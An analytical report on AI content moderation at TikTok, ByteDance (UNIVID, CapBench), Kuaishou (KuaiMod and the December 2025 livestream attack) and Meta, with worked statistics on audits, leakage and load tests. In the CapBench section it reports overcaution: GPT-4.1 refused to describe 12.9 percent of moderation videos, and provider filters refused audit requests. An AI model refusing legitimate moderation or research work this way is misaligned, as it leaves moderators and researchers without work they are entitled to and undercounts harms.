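TikTok could lower the router's threshold to catch more violations, but the ranker would then have more videos to process. *WebOverlay* (2026) measured this trade-off for a different task, the detection of overlays on web pages. At one threshold, the small model forwarded every page with an overlay, but it also forwarded 98.9 percent of all pages. Halving the traffic to the large model meant missing roughly a third of the overlays. That small model ranked pages poorly. TikTok's router may do much better, but showing this would require similar measurements.

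### Auditing the dropped videos

To get the missing measurement, people would have to label a random sample of the videos the router drops. Lawyers use the same method when software sorts documents for a court case. ACEDS's *there is no one size fits all sample size* calls it an elusion test, a check on the documents that nobody plans to review or hand over.

If the router drops D videos and reviewers find k violations in a random sample of n, the estimated number missed is

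M = D × k/n.

A similar sample of the forwarded videos gives F, the number of violations that reached the ranker. Router recall is F/(F + M). In the example, only about 0.1 percent of dropped videos are violations, but these make up a fifth of all violations.

Like any sample of unflagged videos, this one has to be large. With 10,000 labels, the estimate of router recall could easily be as low as 71 percent or as high as 91 percent by chance. With 100,000, it would usually fall between 77 and 83 percent. A platform with a hundred times as many uploads would need no more labels for the same accuracy if its violation rate were the same.

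Sampling some videos more heavily can make the labels go further. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest does this every day, with 10,000 to 100,000 labels for each policy area in typical set-ups. The weight given to video j is

wⱼ = Cⱼ(sⱼ + ε),

where Cⱼ is its number of views, sⱼ is a risk score from an existing model and ε is a small constant that gives even low-scoring videos a chance of selection. Each video's probability of selection on a given draw, pⱼ, is its weight divided by the sum of all weights. To correct for the uneven sampling, the estimate counts each sampled violation 1/pⱼ times before averaging over the draws. Multiplying by Cⱼ as well gives the number of views that violations received.

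In a simulation, using the risk score narrowed the range of uncertainty by about 46 percent, but relying on it too heavily made the range much wider. That danger would be greater in a router audit if sⱼ were the router's own score. The violations the router missed most badly would have the lowest scores, so the sample would seldom include them, and each one included would change the result a lot.

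Labelling mistakes can distort the estimate even more than chance. If the true share of violations is θ, and the labellers have recall r and a false-positive rate f, the measured share is

rθ + f(1 − θ).

If an audit of the 975,000 dropped videos had a recall of 90 percent and a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, it would yield an estimate of about 1,870 missed violations instead of the true 1,000. The estimate of router recall would then be 68 percent instead of 80. Pinterest uses a language model for most of its labelling and checks a random sample of the labels against human reviewers. When the estimate changes unexpectedly, it sends the positives that most affect the estimate to experts. In a router audit, a second review of every apparent violation would be practical because there would be so few.

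Random sampling cannot measure how well the router detects the rarest violations. If a platform receives 100 million uploads and the router drops five videos of an attack, a random sample of 100,000 dropped videos would include one of the five in only about one audit out of 200. To find out whether the router detects such footage, TikTok would have to run known examples through it, after removing those examples and any close copies from the seed bank.

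## UNIVID: ByteDance's model that describes a video before judging it

TikTok's earlier cascade saved money by keeping most uploads away from its large model. A newer system from ByteDance instead runs a seven-billion-parameter video-language model, UNIVID, on every upload to a global short-video platform. UNIVID writes a short description of each video, covering details relevant to the platform's rules, and later stages use the description to check for violations.

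Yang and colleagues, who built UNIVID, prefer descriptions to bare scores because people can read and check them. But on their benchmark, UNIVID's descriptions left out nearly half of the events that made the videos violations. The full system uses more than these descriptions, and in a simulated evaluation it cut the share of views going to missed violations by 42.7 percent.

### From frames to a decision

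UNIVID follows the design of LLaVA-OneVision, an openly available video-language model, and uses Mistral 7B as its language model. It receives evenly spaced frames and a written instruction, and generates the description one token at a time. Training raises the probability of a reference description C with L tokens,

P(C | H_t, H_v) = ∏ P(Cᵢ | H_t, H_v, C₁, …, Cᵢ₋₁), for i = 1, …, L,

where H_t stands for the instruction and H_v for the compressed frames.

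In one published example, the description mentions a professional boxing match, an overlay on the right with adult content and a link beneath it. It then notes that the video may break the rule on adult content and nudity.

OpenAI's GPT-4o drafted the descriptions for training. Annotators corrected mistakes, added missing details and matched each violation to a title in the platform's rulebook. The training data, which also included questions and answers about videos, came to about 6.9 million samples.

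Once UNIVID has described an upload, a risk filter takes the description, the title, the on-screen text and signals from small models for individual policies. A neural network merges these into one vector, and a small classifier for each policy scores it. Videos that reach a policy's threshold go on to the next stage.

A one-billion-parameter model called UNIVID-Lite makes the main decision there. Its developers fine-tuned it on a million human-labelled videos, with five permitted videos for every one that broke a rule. It answers in words, either approving the video or naming the rule it breaks.

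A second model, UNIVID-RAG (short for retrieval-augmented generation), looks for violations that UNIVID-Lite missed. It uses a database of about 100,000 past violations, each stored as a short statement of what happened and which rule it broke. The system finds the three entries closest to the new video's description and puts them in the model's prompt as examples. When moderators label a new violation, Gemini 2.5 Pro turns their notes into another entry.

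The last component detects new trends, such as a "challenge" in which people pour hot water. It reuses vectors the risk filter already computed, so it needs only a small extra classifier and fewer than 50 examples. In a simulation involving dangerous behaviour in schools, adding UNIVID raised recall from 56.7 to 86.7 percent at a precision of 65 percent. Yang and colleagues report this gain for only that one trend.

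### The case for descriptions

A description might mention a man hitting someone with a bottle, which a moderator can look for in the video, whereas a violence score of 0.83 doesn't show what triggered it. Descriptions also allow one model to serve many policies. Yang and colleagues say replacing ByteDance's separate policy models with UNIVID freed 1,900 Nvidia A30 processors. Other departments can reuse the stored text. In a simulated advertising application, keywords from UNIVID were 81 percent accurate.

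Reading UNIVID's description is only a limited check on UNIVID-Lite's decision, because the decision is not based on the description. UNIVID-Lite works from the frames and accompanying text, and its published prompt does not include the description. The description comes from a separate model and may agree with the decision without having influenced it. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that their training does not explicitly tie the descriptions to the platform's policy guidelines.

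Descriptions are also much more useful for checking a decision to flag a video than a decision to approve one. A moderator can look for a weapon that the description mentions, but the description gives no reason to look for one it omits. A stage that had only the description could not recover the missing information.

UNIVID's system has some protection against this. The risk filter also receives other signals, and UNIVID added only 5.9 points to the filter's simulated recall. UNIVID-Lite can find details in the frames that the description omits, but only if the filter forwards the video.

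### CapBench

Yang and colleagues built a benchmark, CapBench, to evaluate the descriptions. It contains 17,210 videos, 11,476 of them with violations. It is much larger than the 1,000-video benchmark from Kuaishou's KuaiMod project, and its videos come from around the world.

Each video has a reference description that people have refined. Gemini 2.5 Pro splits this description into at most ten short events and marks those that are evidence of a violation. In a video of three men on a motorcycle, for example, the violating events are the three men riding together and none of them wearing a helmet, while the passing trees are an ordinary event. Gemini then checks whether the tested model's description supports each event. Violation recall is the share of violating events that the description supports.

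| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | UNIVID-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 63.8% | 56.3% | 45.9% |
| Sexual abuse and nudity | 44.3% | 51.3% | 17.4% |
| Mental health and harassment | 55.6% | 50.2% | 32.3% |
| Dangerous and regulated activities | 57.6% | 57.7% | 42.5% |
| Misinformation and deception | 67.5% | 50.1% | 57.6% |
| **Overall violation recall** | **55.1%** | **54.3%** | **36.1%** |
| **Cost per million videos** | **$3,444** | **$180** | **$4,830** |

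UNIVID almost matches Gemini overall at about a nineteenth of the cost. An openly available model with a similar design but no moderation training scored only 13.0 percent, so the specialised training clearly matters. Yang and colleagues write that UNIVID beats GPT-4.1 in every category, but their own table shows GPT-4.1 ahead on misinformation and deception. (Their text also names GPT-4o as the model tested, where the tables have GPT-4.1.)

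UNIVID's violation recall of 54.3 percent measures the share of violating events that its descriptions mention, so the model doesn't necessarily miss 45.7 percent of violating videos. A description that mentioned the three riders but not the missing helmets would include only half the events and still give a moderator enough to act on. In other videos, the description may omit the only violating event. CapBench doesn't report how many videos have at least one violating event in their descriptions, which would be more useful to a platform.

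It also doesn't report how often a description of a harmless video wrongly mentions a violation. The closest figure is precision on the harmless videos, which was 82.3 percent for UNIVID and 95.2 percent for Gemini. So the reference didn't support about 18 percent of the events UNIVID described in harmless videos, though many of these may have had nothing to do with the rules.

Part of GPT-4.1's low score comes from refusals. Safety training can stop general models from describing sexual or violent material, and GPT-4.1 refused in 12.9 percent of cases, leaving an empty description. If the refusals were spread evenly across violating and non-violating videos, its recall on the videos it did describe would be about 41 percent. If every refusal fell on a violating video, that recall would be about 45 percent. Refusals therefore explain at most perhaps half of the gap between GPT-4.1 and UNIVID,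 assuming GPT-4.1 would have described the refused videos about as well as the others.

Refusals are rarer when fewer of the videos are violations, but they still matter. In *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models*, Saffari and Pierri (2026) used general models to estimate how much harmful material TikTok showed to accounts in France, Italy and Sweden. Providers' safety filters refused only 1.1 percent of requests, but the refusals led to an undercount of the most explicit harms. If a platform sent every refused video to a person, 100 million uploads a day would produce 1.1 million videos to review at that rate.

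The comparison is less certain because Gemini split the reference descriptions into events, judged every model's answers and was also one of the models tested. In *Similar Scores, Opposite Failures*, Khedia, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026) found signs of bias when they used a newer version, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to list faults in video descriptions. It listed an average of 1.19 faults in Gemini's own descriptions and between 1.64 and 2.48 in those of four other models, but human reviewers accepted Gemini's overviews least often of the five. Gemini wrote the shortest descriptions, which may explain some of the difference.

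A similar bias in CapBench would favor Gemini over UNIVID. But the reference descriptions come from the same company as UNIVID's training data and probably follow similar conventions, which would help UNIVID. Because biases are possible in both directions, the 0.8-point difference in overall recall does not establish which model is better. Having people judge a random sample of the answers would help settle the question.

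### Why descriptions leave events out

An event may be missing from a description because no sampled frame showed it, because the model lost it while encoding or compressing the frames, or because the language model left it out. CapBench scores these three failures the same way. *Beneath the Scores* (2026) argues that most video benchmarks share this problem because they evaluate only the final output, which gives little evidence of where an error began.

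Replacing UNIVID's vision encoder with a weaker one cut violation recall by 9.5 points, while replacing its language model with a much smaller one, of one billion parameters, cut it by only 2.2 points, to 52.1 percent. The quality of the visual information therefore seems to matter more than the size of the language model. Using higher-resolution images made little difference and took many more tokens. Yang and colleagues published no test with different numbers of frames.

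Better visual information would not prevent every omission. *NOAH* (Lee, Kim et al., 2025) tested whether models would mention clips inserted into unrelated videos. Each clip was at least an eighth as long as the original video, so that frame sampling would not skip it. Given eight frames, LLaVA-OneVision, whose design UNIVID follows, left out 43.8 percent of the inserted events. The paper attributes such omissions partly to a bias toward coherent stories, acquired in training, that leads models to leave out events that do not fit.

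In a more controlled version, Lee and colleagues gave LLaVA-OneVision eight frames from the original video and one from the inserted clip. Its descriptions left out 58.4 percent of the inserted events, but it correctly answered 83 percent of yes-or-no questions about whether particular events were present. Such questions are easier because they name the event to look for, but the gap still suggests that information about some events reached the language model and was left out of its descriptions.

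This is a reason to ask about specific rules as well as for a general description. TikTok's earlier ranker worked that way, and UNIVID-Lite also judges the frames directly. UNIVID's omission rate may be lower than LLaVA-OneVision's, because the *NOAH* videos are ordinary footage and UNIVID is trained to focus on violations. But violations, like the inserted clips, may occupy a short part of an otherwise unremarkable video.

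Newer models still make these mistakes. Khedia and colleagues, who work for the data-annotation company Deccan AI, had people correct 1,144 descriptions that six current models had written of short, harmless clips. The models wrote an overview of each clip and separate descriptions of its successive parts. Annotators marked an important omission in 11.5 percent of cases when they judged the overviews, and in 17.9 percent when they went through the clips part by part.

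In 35.1 percent of cases where an annotator accepted the overview of a clip without changes, the same annotator rejected at least one description of a part of the clip. An acceptable overview was therefore weak evidence that the model had understood the whole clip. For moderation, this favours a list of events with timestamps over UNIVID's single paragraph of up to 150 words, because a reviewer could check each entry against the matching part of the video.

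Models also describe things that never happened. In one clip, a person held a bottle in one hand and wiped a tiled wall with a cloth in the other. Gemini 3.1 Pro described two people squeezing and twisting the fabric together. The description was readable, and only someone who had watched the clip could have known it was wrong.

### Results for the whole system

Yang and colleagues report that with the new system, view-weighted leakage fell 42.7 percent, from 0.255 to 0.146 percent, and the "overkill rate" fell from 35.4 to 22.3 percent. Both results come from a simulated evaluation, although the system is in use on the platform.

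If leakage means the share of all views that go to missed violations, the system would reduce these from 2,550 to 1,460 in every million views. Recall still depends on how many views violations would have attracted without moderation. If v is that share and R the recall weighted by views, then

leakage = v(1 − R).

R would have risen from about 75 to 85 percent with v at 1 percent, and from 49 to 71 percent with v at 0.5 percent.

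Measuring leakage this low takes a large sample, as does auditing dropped videos. If reviewers checked the videos behind 10,000 randomly chosen views, they would expect to find about 26 violations under the old system and 15 under the new one, a gap that could plausibly arise by chance. With 100,000 views, they would expect about 255 and 146, which would be convincing evidence of a real difference. Yang and colleagues give neither a sample size nor a margin of error.

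Yang and colleagues do not define overkill precisely either. The most natural reading is the share of flags that are wrong, which would mean that precision rose from 64.6 to 77.7 percent, close to the 78.3 percent they report separately for UNIVID-Lite and UNIVID-RAG combined. Overkill is unlikely to be the false-positive rate, because the system apparently flags only about 1.5 percent of all videos, and it could not do so if it flagged 22.3 percent of permitted ones.

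Those separate tests show what each model adds. The table is based on the assumption that the paper's "violation rate" is the share of videos flagged. Existing checks miss some violations, and leakage recall appears to be the share of these that the listed system finds.

| System | Flags per 100,000 videos | Correct | Wrong | Leakage recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older pipeline | 1,380 | 1,049 | 331 | 39.3% |
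| UNIVID-Lite | 1,340 | 1,144 | 196 | 51.1% |
| UNIVID-Lite and UNIVID-RAG | 1,480 | 1,159 | 321 | 53.6% |

UNIVID-Lite is better than the older pipeline on every measure, with more correct flags and far fewer wrong ones. Adding UNIVID-RAG produces another 140 flags, of which only about 15 are correct (anywhere from about 5 to 24, because the published percentages are rounded). The extra flags may be worthwhile if people review them and the additional violations are serious, but they would be a poor basis for automatic removal.

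At 65 percent precision, UNIVID raised the risk filter's recall on leaked violations from 33.3 to 59.8 percent. Yang and colleagues also report that after the new filter launched, "violation hit volume" rose by 11.5 percent and precision rose from 35.9 to 75.6 percent. If hits are flags, the number of correct flags more than doubled. If hits are confirmed violations, the system found 11.5 percent more of them while flagging about half as many videos. Either would be a substantial improvement. Yang and colleagues attribute these figures to live traffic, but they introduce that part of their paper as simulated results, so it isn't clear how much chance uploaders had to respond to the change.

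### Brief events and the cost of more frames

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that UNIVID may miss content outside the frames it samples. They mention violations that appear in only a single frame, but an ordinary event lasting several seconds can also fall between sampled frames.

Take a 120-second video in which someone assaults another person for four seconds. With 12 evenly spaced frames, there is one every ten seconds. If the assault is equally likely to start at any time, the chance that at least one frame falls within it is about 40 percent. For an event of length d in a video of length T, with n frames, the chance is roughly

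min(1, nd/T).

The platform needs T/d frames, or 30, to guarantee that one shows the assault. But one frame may show only two people standing close together. Guaranteeing k frames of the assault takes kT/d frames, or 60 for two.

| Frames in 120 seconds | Interval | Chance of at least one frame of the assault | Guaranteed frames | Visual tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10 s | about 40% | 0 | 792 |
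| 30 | 4 s | 100% | 1 | 1,980 |
| 60 | 2 s | 100% | 2 | 3,960 |
| 120 | 1 s | 100% | 4 | 7,920 |

UNIVID's token rate and the number of frames it samples are not public. The token counts therefore use the lower of Google's two rates for Gemini, 66 tokens per frame, and the 12 frames are only an illustration. A fixed number of frames samples short videos more densely than long ones. Twelve frames in a 15-second clip are only 1.25 seconds apart and would catch any four-second event.

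UNIVID's price gives a rough idea of what sampling more frames would cost. One H100 processor handles 5.7 videos a second, so a million videos take about 49 processor-hours, and the quoted $180 per million works out at $3.70 per processor-hour. If UNIVID used 12 frames per video and its whole cost grew in proportion, 30 frames would raise the price to $450 per million. The real increase would probably be smaller, since the instruction and the finished description would stay about the same length. At 100 million uploads a day, the extra frames would add at most $27,000 to the daily cost, and the total would still be far below the price of running Gemini 2.5 Pro.

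Giving a model more frames does not always improve its decisions. When Lee and colleagues raised the number of frames from 8 to 64, the share of inserted events that mPLUG-Owl3 omitted fell from 57.2 to 33.6 percent, while LLaVA-NeXT-Video's stayed at around 75 percent. LLaVA-OneVision improved at 16 frames but lost most of the gain at 32. All the inserted clips were long, so these results reflect how the models use the frames more than the chance of sampling a brief event.

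Saffari and Pierri compared using eight frames, with the video's caption and a transcript, to uploading the whole video to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They measured agreement with human labels by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The eight-frame method scored 0.42. The whole-video method scored 0.38 and cost about twice as much per request. It later flagged more videos as harmful, by 3 to 12 percentage points depending on the country and age group, but more human labels would be needed to tell how many of the extra flags were correct. The reference set had only 300 videos and did not single out brief events, so it does not show that eight frames are enough to detect such events.

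A platform could also keep costs down by using fewer tokens for each frame. *Sink-Token-Aware Pruning for Fine-Grained Video Understanding in Efficient Video LLMs* (2026) reports tests in which models kept only a tenth of their visual tokens. On ARGUS, a benchmark for video descriptions, the omission score (higher is worse) rose from 73.3 to about 79 or 81 with two existing methods, and to about 76 or 77 with the paper's improvement. Accepting that loss in order to sample more frames could make sense for a four-second assault that sparse sampling would probably miss, but it would be a poor choice for small print that stays on the screen throughout.

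Sampling only selected videos more densely would take even less computation. If a platform used 12 frames from every upload and another 120 from each of the most-viewed 1 percent, the average would be 13.2 frames per video, or 10 percent more. This could reduce view-weighted leakage considerably, but the second check would come only after many people had watched the video. An assault in a little-watched video would still have about a 40 percent chance of appearing in at least one of the 12 frames.

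## Kuaishou: a published moderation model and the livestream attack of December 2025

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform with more than 400 million daily users, published a moderation model called KuaiMod in April 2025. It correctly classified 92.4 percent of the videos in the company's benchmark. Eight months later, on the night of 22 December, thousands of automated accounts filled Kuaishou's livestreams with pornography and violence, and the company eventually shut down livestreaming for everyone.

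No source reports that KuaiMod was checking livestreams during the attack, so the attack is not evidence that the model failed. A high benchmark score also doesn't show that a platform can stop such an attack, because it measures accuracy on a fixed set of videos, not how fast the platform can act when thousands of violations start at once.

### How KuaiMod learns from past cases

Kuaishou's manual moderation guidelines list every type of violation in detail. In *VLM as Policy*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compare these guidelines to civil law, in which judges apply a written code, and argue that such rules adapt too slowly to new trends. They modelled KuaiMod on common law, in which earlier decisions guide later ones. KuaiMod learns from videos that people have already judged, and engineers update it by adding new cases.

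The comparison is loose because KuaiMod learns from its cases during training, so nobody can name the precedent behind a particular decision. ByteDance's UNIVID-RAG, by contrast, looks up similar violations each time it judges a video.

KuaiMod is a seven-billion-parameter version of YuanQi, Kuaishou's general video-language model. For the published tests, it was trained on 24,562 labelled videos. A larger version of YuanQi was given each video with its human label, explained why the label fitted, and turned the explanation into a step-by-step review. Each review describes the frames, analyses that description alongside the title, on-screen text and speech, and checks whether this is enough to choose a label. If it isn't, the review also considers viewers' comments. It ends with a label and the main reasons. People corrected errors in these reviews, and KuaiMod learned to write similar reviews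 without being given the label.

Because the larger model had the answer in advance, its explanations may justify a label without showing how anyone could have reached it. Still, recall fell from 84.6 to 72.0 percent when Lu and colleagues left out this step.

A second round of training targets mistakes. KuaiMod reviews its training videos several times each, and the engineers pair a correct review, y_r, with an incorrect one, y_w. For each pair, the training process tries to reduce the loss

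L = −log σ(β log[π(y_r | x) / π₀(y_r | x)] − β log[π(y_w | x) / π₀(y_w | x)]).

Here x is the video and its text, π is the probability the model assigns to a review, π₀ is the probability it assigned before this round, and σ(z) is 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The constant β controls how strongly the ratios affect the loss. The loss starts at about 0.69, when both ratios are 1, and falls as the correct review becomes more likely relative to the incorrect one. This method, called direct preference optimization, cut the number of permitted benchmark videos that KuaiMod wrongly flagged from 45 to 11.

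Kuaishou repeats this kind of training daily with a few hundred new cases. The system provisionally labels heavily reported or disliked videos as violations, and popular or highly rated ones as permitted. When KuaiMod disagrees with that label, a person decides. Sometimes the reviewer agrees with KuaiMod that a video is allowed despite complaints, and the new training example then explains what may have bothered viewers and why the rules allow the video.

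These updates can follow a new trend quickly, but only if viewers' reactions to it conflict with the model's decisions. If KuaiMod approves a violating video and viewers enjoy it, the video won't become a new case.

### The benchmark and the live trials

The KuaiMod benchmark contains 1,000 videos from the platform, including 422 violations. Lu and colleagues removed identifying details and illegal material before releasing it. The table converts the percentages they reported into numbers of videos.

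| Model | Violations caught (of 422) | Permitted videos wrongly flagged (of 578) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| YuanQi-7B without moderation training | 213 | 264 | 52.7% |
| GPT-4o | 338 | 154 | 76.2% |
| InternVL-7B trained on labels alone | 344 | 99 | 82.3% |
| InternVL-7B trained by KuaiMod's method | 352 | 32 | 89.8% |
| KuaiMod | 357 | 11 | 92.4% |

(Lu and colleagues appear to have put some figures for GPT-4o and InternVL in the wrong columns. The numbers here are the ones that agree with the published accuracy.)

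KuaiMod caught only 19 more violations than GPT-4o, but it wrongly flagged 143 fewer videos. Most of that advantage seems to come from the training method, since InternVL, an openly available model, also wrongly flagged far fewer when the engineers trained it the same way. Lu and colleagues say KuaiMod is about as accurate as human review, but they publish no human score on the benchmark.

The choice of videos probably left few borderline cases, making the task easier than everyday moderation. The permitted videos came from a queue that people had already reviewed for quality, and they had no user reports and dislike rates below 0.1 percent. The violations came from videos with more than 30 reports, a dislike rate above 50 percent or overwhelmingly negative comments. Lu and colleagues then kept only videos on which the annotators agreed.

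The models also received viewers' comments, which had helped determine which videos entered the benchmark. A model could therefore get some answers right from the mood of the comments. RoBERTa, a text-only model, classified nearly three-quarters of the videos correctly. Lu and colleagues don't report a test without comments, which would show how much KuaiMod depends on them. That dependence matters for new uploads and livestreams, which have no comments when they begin.

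If only 0.5 percent of videos were violations, as in the earlier examples, KuaiMod's precision would fall from 97 percent to about 18 percent with the same error rates.

The live trials covered two parts of Kuaishou, each with more than 10 million daily users. KuaiMod examined videos with more than five user reports, and the platform stopped promoting those that KuaiMod judged to be violations. The rate of user reports fell by 24.3 percent in one part and 19.0 percent in the other, and the number of daily users barely changed.

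This is good evidence that viewers found less to complain about, but weaker evidence that Kuaishou caught more violations, because reports would also fall if KuaiMod suppressed permitted videos that people disliked. The trials don't measure early detection either. If one viewer in 1,000 reported a violating video, about 6,000 people would have watched it before KuaiMod examined it.

Kuaishou also uses KuaiMod's labels in its recommendations. It removes videos that clearly break the law or could cause severe harm, but it deliberately continues to show selected users some of the other violating videos that KuaiMod detects. In the trial of this approach, total viewing time rose by 0.063 percent. Anyone reporting a leakage figure for Kuaishou would have to state whether it counts these videos.

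### The night of 22 December

The explicit streams appeared at about 10 p.m. Attackers used about 17,000 bot accounts to broadcast prerecorded pornographic and violent videos for 90 minutes, according to Li (2025) in *AI-powered cyberattack on Kuaishou exposes need to bolster defenses*, an article in the state newspaper China Daily. The number of accounts and the duration come from Qi-Anxin, a Chinese cybersecurity firm that tracked the attack.

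In a Straits Times article, *'Has Kuaishou gone mad?'*, Ng (2025) cited Chinese media reports that some of the streams had tens of thousands of viewers. Kuaishou quickly banned some accounts, but new ones continued to broadcast. One user complained that reporting the streams was useless. Some viewers recorded the streams and shared the recordings through other services.

By midnight Kuaishou had removed all streams from its livestreaming section, including legitimate ones. The service began to return at about 2 a.m., according to *Kuaishou’s Shares Slide After Hackers Flood Livestreams With Explicit Content* (Lv, 2025), a report for the business news service Yicai.

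Kuaishou gave its first account the next day, in its *Voluntary Announcement* (2025) to the Hong Kong stock exchange. It blamed "cyberthreat actors" and said that it had started its emergency plan "at the first instance", that its other services were unaffected and that it had informed the police. It gave no cause, duration or number of streams. Li (2025), in *Kuaishou reports cyberattack as explicit content flood livestreams*, reported the company as saying that the streams had temporarily overwhelmed its moderation systems, which the filing does not mention.

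The Beijing Cyberspace Administration fined Kuaishou 119.1 million yuan, or about $17 million, on 6 February 2026. It found that Kuaishou had not promptly dealt with vulnerabilities and other security risks in its systems, and had not acted immediately to stop or remove illegal material that users posted (Cao, 2026, *Video platform hit with fine by Beijing cyberspace authorities*). The regulator considered these failures severe. It imposed the fine under China's Cybersecurity Law and also ordered the company to correct the problems, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China issued CNY 119.1 million fine against Kuaishou Technology* (2026).

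Kuaishou accepted the penalty and changed its account of its response, acknowledging that technical and management shortcomings had delayed its handling of the material (Guo, 2026, *Kuaishou Fined US$16.5 Million Over Pornographic Livestreaming*). That acknowledgement is hard to reconcile with an emergency plan that had worked as intended from the start. The fine equaled about seven and a half hours of the company's revenue at its third-quarter 2025 rate.

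Outside experts offered more detailed explanations, but no news report says that any of them had access to Kuaishou's internal records. Wang Liejun of Qi-Anxin said the attackers posted dozens of illegal items a second, far more than human moderators could handle, and that platforms such as Kuaishou relied too heavily on manual defences. Li Huaisheng, a specialist in cyber law, compared the attack to sending 100 pretend customers to keep a clerk busy. Francis Fong of the Hong Kong Information Technology Federation thought the streams probably showed AI-generated faces or looped recordings. China Daily called the attack "AI-powered" in a headline, but neither the company's filing nor the regulator's findings support that description. Qi-Anxin also said the attack had compromised user data, a claim that appears in neither the filing nor the findings.

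### Recognition may not have been the weak point

Pornography is one of the most familiar kinds of violation, so Kuaishou should have had plenty of similar material to train its systems on, unlike Facebook before the Christchurch attack. The early bans suggest that Kuaishou recognised at least some of the streams.

This does not rule out a failure of recognition. The classifiers may have missed many streams, or run too rarely to catch them early. They may also have correctly flagged streams that then had to wait for a person to confirm the decision. The security weaknesses the regulator found may have kept checks or bans from taking effect. The published evidence is not enough to tell which of these happened, and more than one may have.

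Even quick and accurate removal can leave many violations visible if attackers keep starting new streams. Suppose λ violating streams start each second and each stays up for W seconds on average. If both figures hold steady, the average number live at any moment is

N = λW,

a result known as Little's law. If each of the 17,000 accounts had started one stream, spread evenly over 90 minutes, λ would have been about 3.1. With an average removal time of ten seconds, about 31 violating streams would have been live at any moment. With ten minutes, the number would have been about 1,900.

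A better model can reduce W if slow or uncertain recognition is causing the delay. Reducing λ means controlling who can go live. Fong recommended restricting every new account until its behaviour shows that it is legitimate, which would also inconvenience honest newcomers.

### What a load test would measure

A load test checks how a system performs as its workload rises. For livestream moderation, an authorised team could send ordinary traffic, mixed with harmless clips that the system treats as violations, to an isolated copy of the platform. The team would raise the number of these clips in steps, well beyond any expected peak. The clips would be easy to recognise, so that delays in the rest of the system would stand out.

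One thing to measure is the **length of the queue** at each stage, from automated checks to human review to the removal itself. If items arrive at a rate λ and a stage can handle μ a second, a queue that starts empty grows whenever λ is greater than μ. After t seconds it contains

Q = (λ − μ)t

items. If the stage handles them in order of arrival, the newest will wait Q/μ seconds.

Suppose a platform receives six ordinary flags a second and has 300 reviewers who each take 30 seconds per decision, so together they can make ten decisions a second. The table compares an attack at the rate implied by 17,000 streams in 90 minutes with one at 24 streams a second, the lowest rate that fits Wang's "dozens".

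| | 3.1 violating streams a second | 24 violating streams a second |
|---|---|---|
| All flags per second | 9.1 | 30 |
| Queue after 10 minutes | almost none | 12,000 |
| Wait for the newest flag | short | 20 minutes |
| Queue after 90 minutes | almost none | 108,000 |
| Wait for the newest flag | short | 3 hours |

The same team would cope with the slower attack and fail completely against the faster one. Kuaishou has not published the size of its review team or how fast streams arrived, so outsiders cannot tell which case was closer to what happened. Grouping duplicate user reports and reviewing the most-watched streams first would reduce the harm, and a test could compare results with and without these measures.

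Automated checks can also fall behind. Lu and colleagues report that KuaiMod processes 6.81 videos a second on 48 graphics processors and handles an average of 600,000 videos a day, or 6.94 a second. If 6.81 a second is the system's maximum, it has no spare capacity. An hour at twice the average volume would then leave about 25,000 videos waiting, and the newest would wait about an hour. That delay might be acceptable for an ordinary upload that few people have seen, but viewers would be watching a livestream throughout.

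Livestreams also need repeated checks. To check 100,000 simultaneous streams once a minute at KuaiMod's published speed, a platform would need more than 11,000 processors of the same type. A cascade like TikTok's would need far fewer on a normal day. But its second stage has enough capacity only while the first forwards a small share of the traffic, and an attack with obvious violations would raise that share sharply.

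**Time to removal** is the result that matters most to viewers. The clock should start when the violation first appears on screen, because starting it at the first flag or user report would hide slow detection. The mean or median can also mislead. If a platform removed 90 percent of violating streams after ten seconds and the rest after an hour, the median would be ten seconds and the mean just over six minutes. The results must include streams that are still live when the test ends, because excluding them would leave out the worst failures. Counting the total viewing minutes on violating streams would show whether the slow removals also had the largest audiences.

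The test should also record what the system does when checks fall behind. It may let unchecked streams continue, which protects legitimate broadcasters but gives attackers more time. It may also hold new streams until they are checked, stop only new accounts from going live, or remove streams without waiting for a reviewer. The team would need to know how much traffic triggers each response and whether someone has to approve it.

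Automatic removal is particularly risky on livestreams because every check is another chance to make a mistake. KuaiMod wrongly flagged 1.9 percent of the permitted videos in its benchmark. If a model checked a stream every minute and made independent errors at that rate, it would cut off about 68 percent of harmless hour-long streams. The true figure should be lower because the errors would not be independent. A model that accepts a scene once will probably accept it again a minute later. A platform could require two flags in a row before acting, which would delay removal by a minute.

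Kuaishou eventually used a complete shutdown, which interrupts every legitimate stream. A load test would show whether a narrower response, such as pausing broadcasts from new accounts, could contain a similar attack. The test should continue after the extra traffic stops, because a long queue takes time to clear. In the faster example above, reviewers would have spare capacity for only four decisions a second once the attack ended, so they would need seven and a half hours to clear the backlog.

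## Meta's replacement of human reviewers and the evidence comparing models with people

During the attack on Kuaishou, human review may have been too slow to keep up. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is handing much of its reviewers' work to large language models. Meta says the models make 13 percent fewer mistakes than people and find 10 percent more violations, but it has not published the tests behind those figures. In a detailed public comparison from 2025 that used video, every model made at least four times as many mistakes as the human reviewers, although the models are now old and had no training in moderation.

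### From a gradual rollout to half of all reviews

Meta (2026) announced in March that it planned to introduce more advanced AI systems over "the next few years" and rely less on outside vendors. It would deploy each system only after the system had consistently outperformed existing methods. The systems would take over repetitive reviews of graphic material and moderation in areas where offenders keep changing their tactics, such as drug sales and scams. People would still make the riskiest decisions, including those on appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police.

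In June the Financial Times reported a much faster pace. According to The Decoder's summary, *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, language models had taken over roughly half of human review requests in 2025, and Meta planned to raise their share above 90 percent for some types of content by the end of 2026. The newspaper said Meta expected to save billions of dollars a year, but Meta disputed that cost was the reason and cited the quality of the models' decisions.

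The date of the 50 percent figure is uncertain. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) gives it as the share in June 2026. The headline also describes a share of review requests as a share of staff. The two shares could be quite different if the cases left for people take longer.

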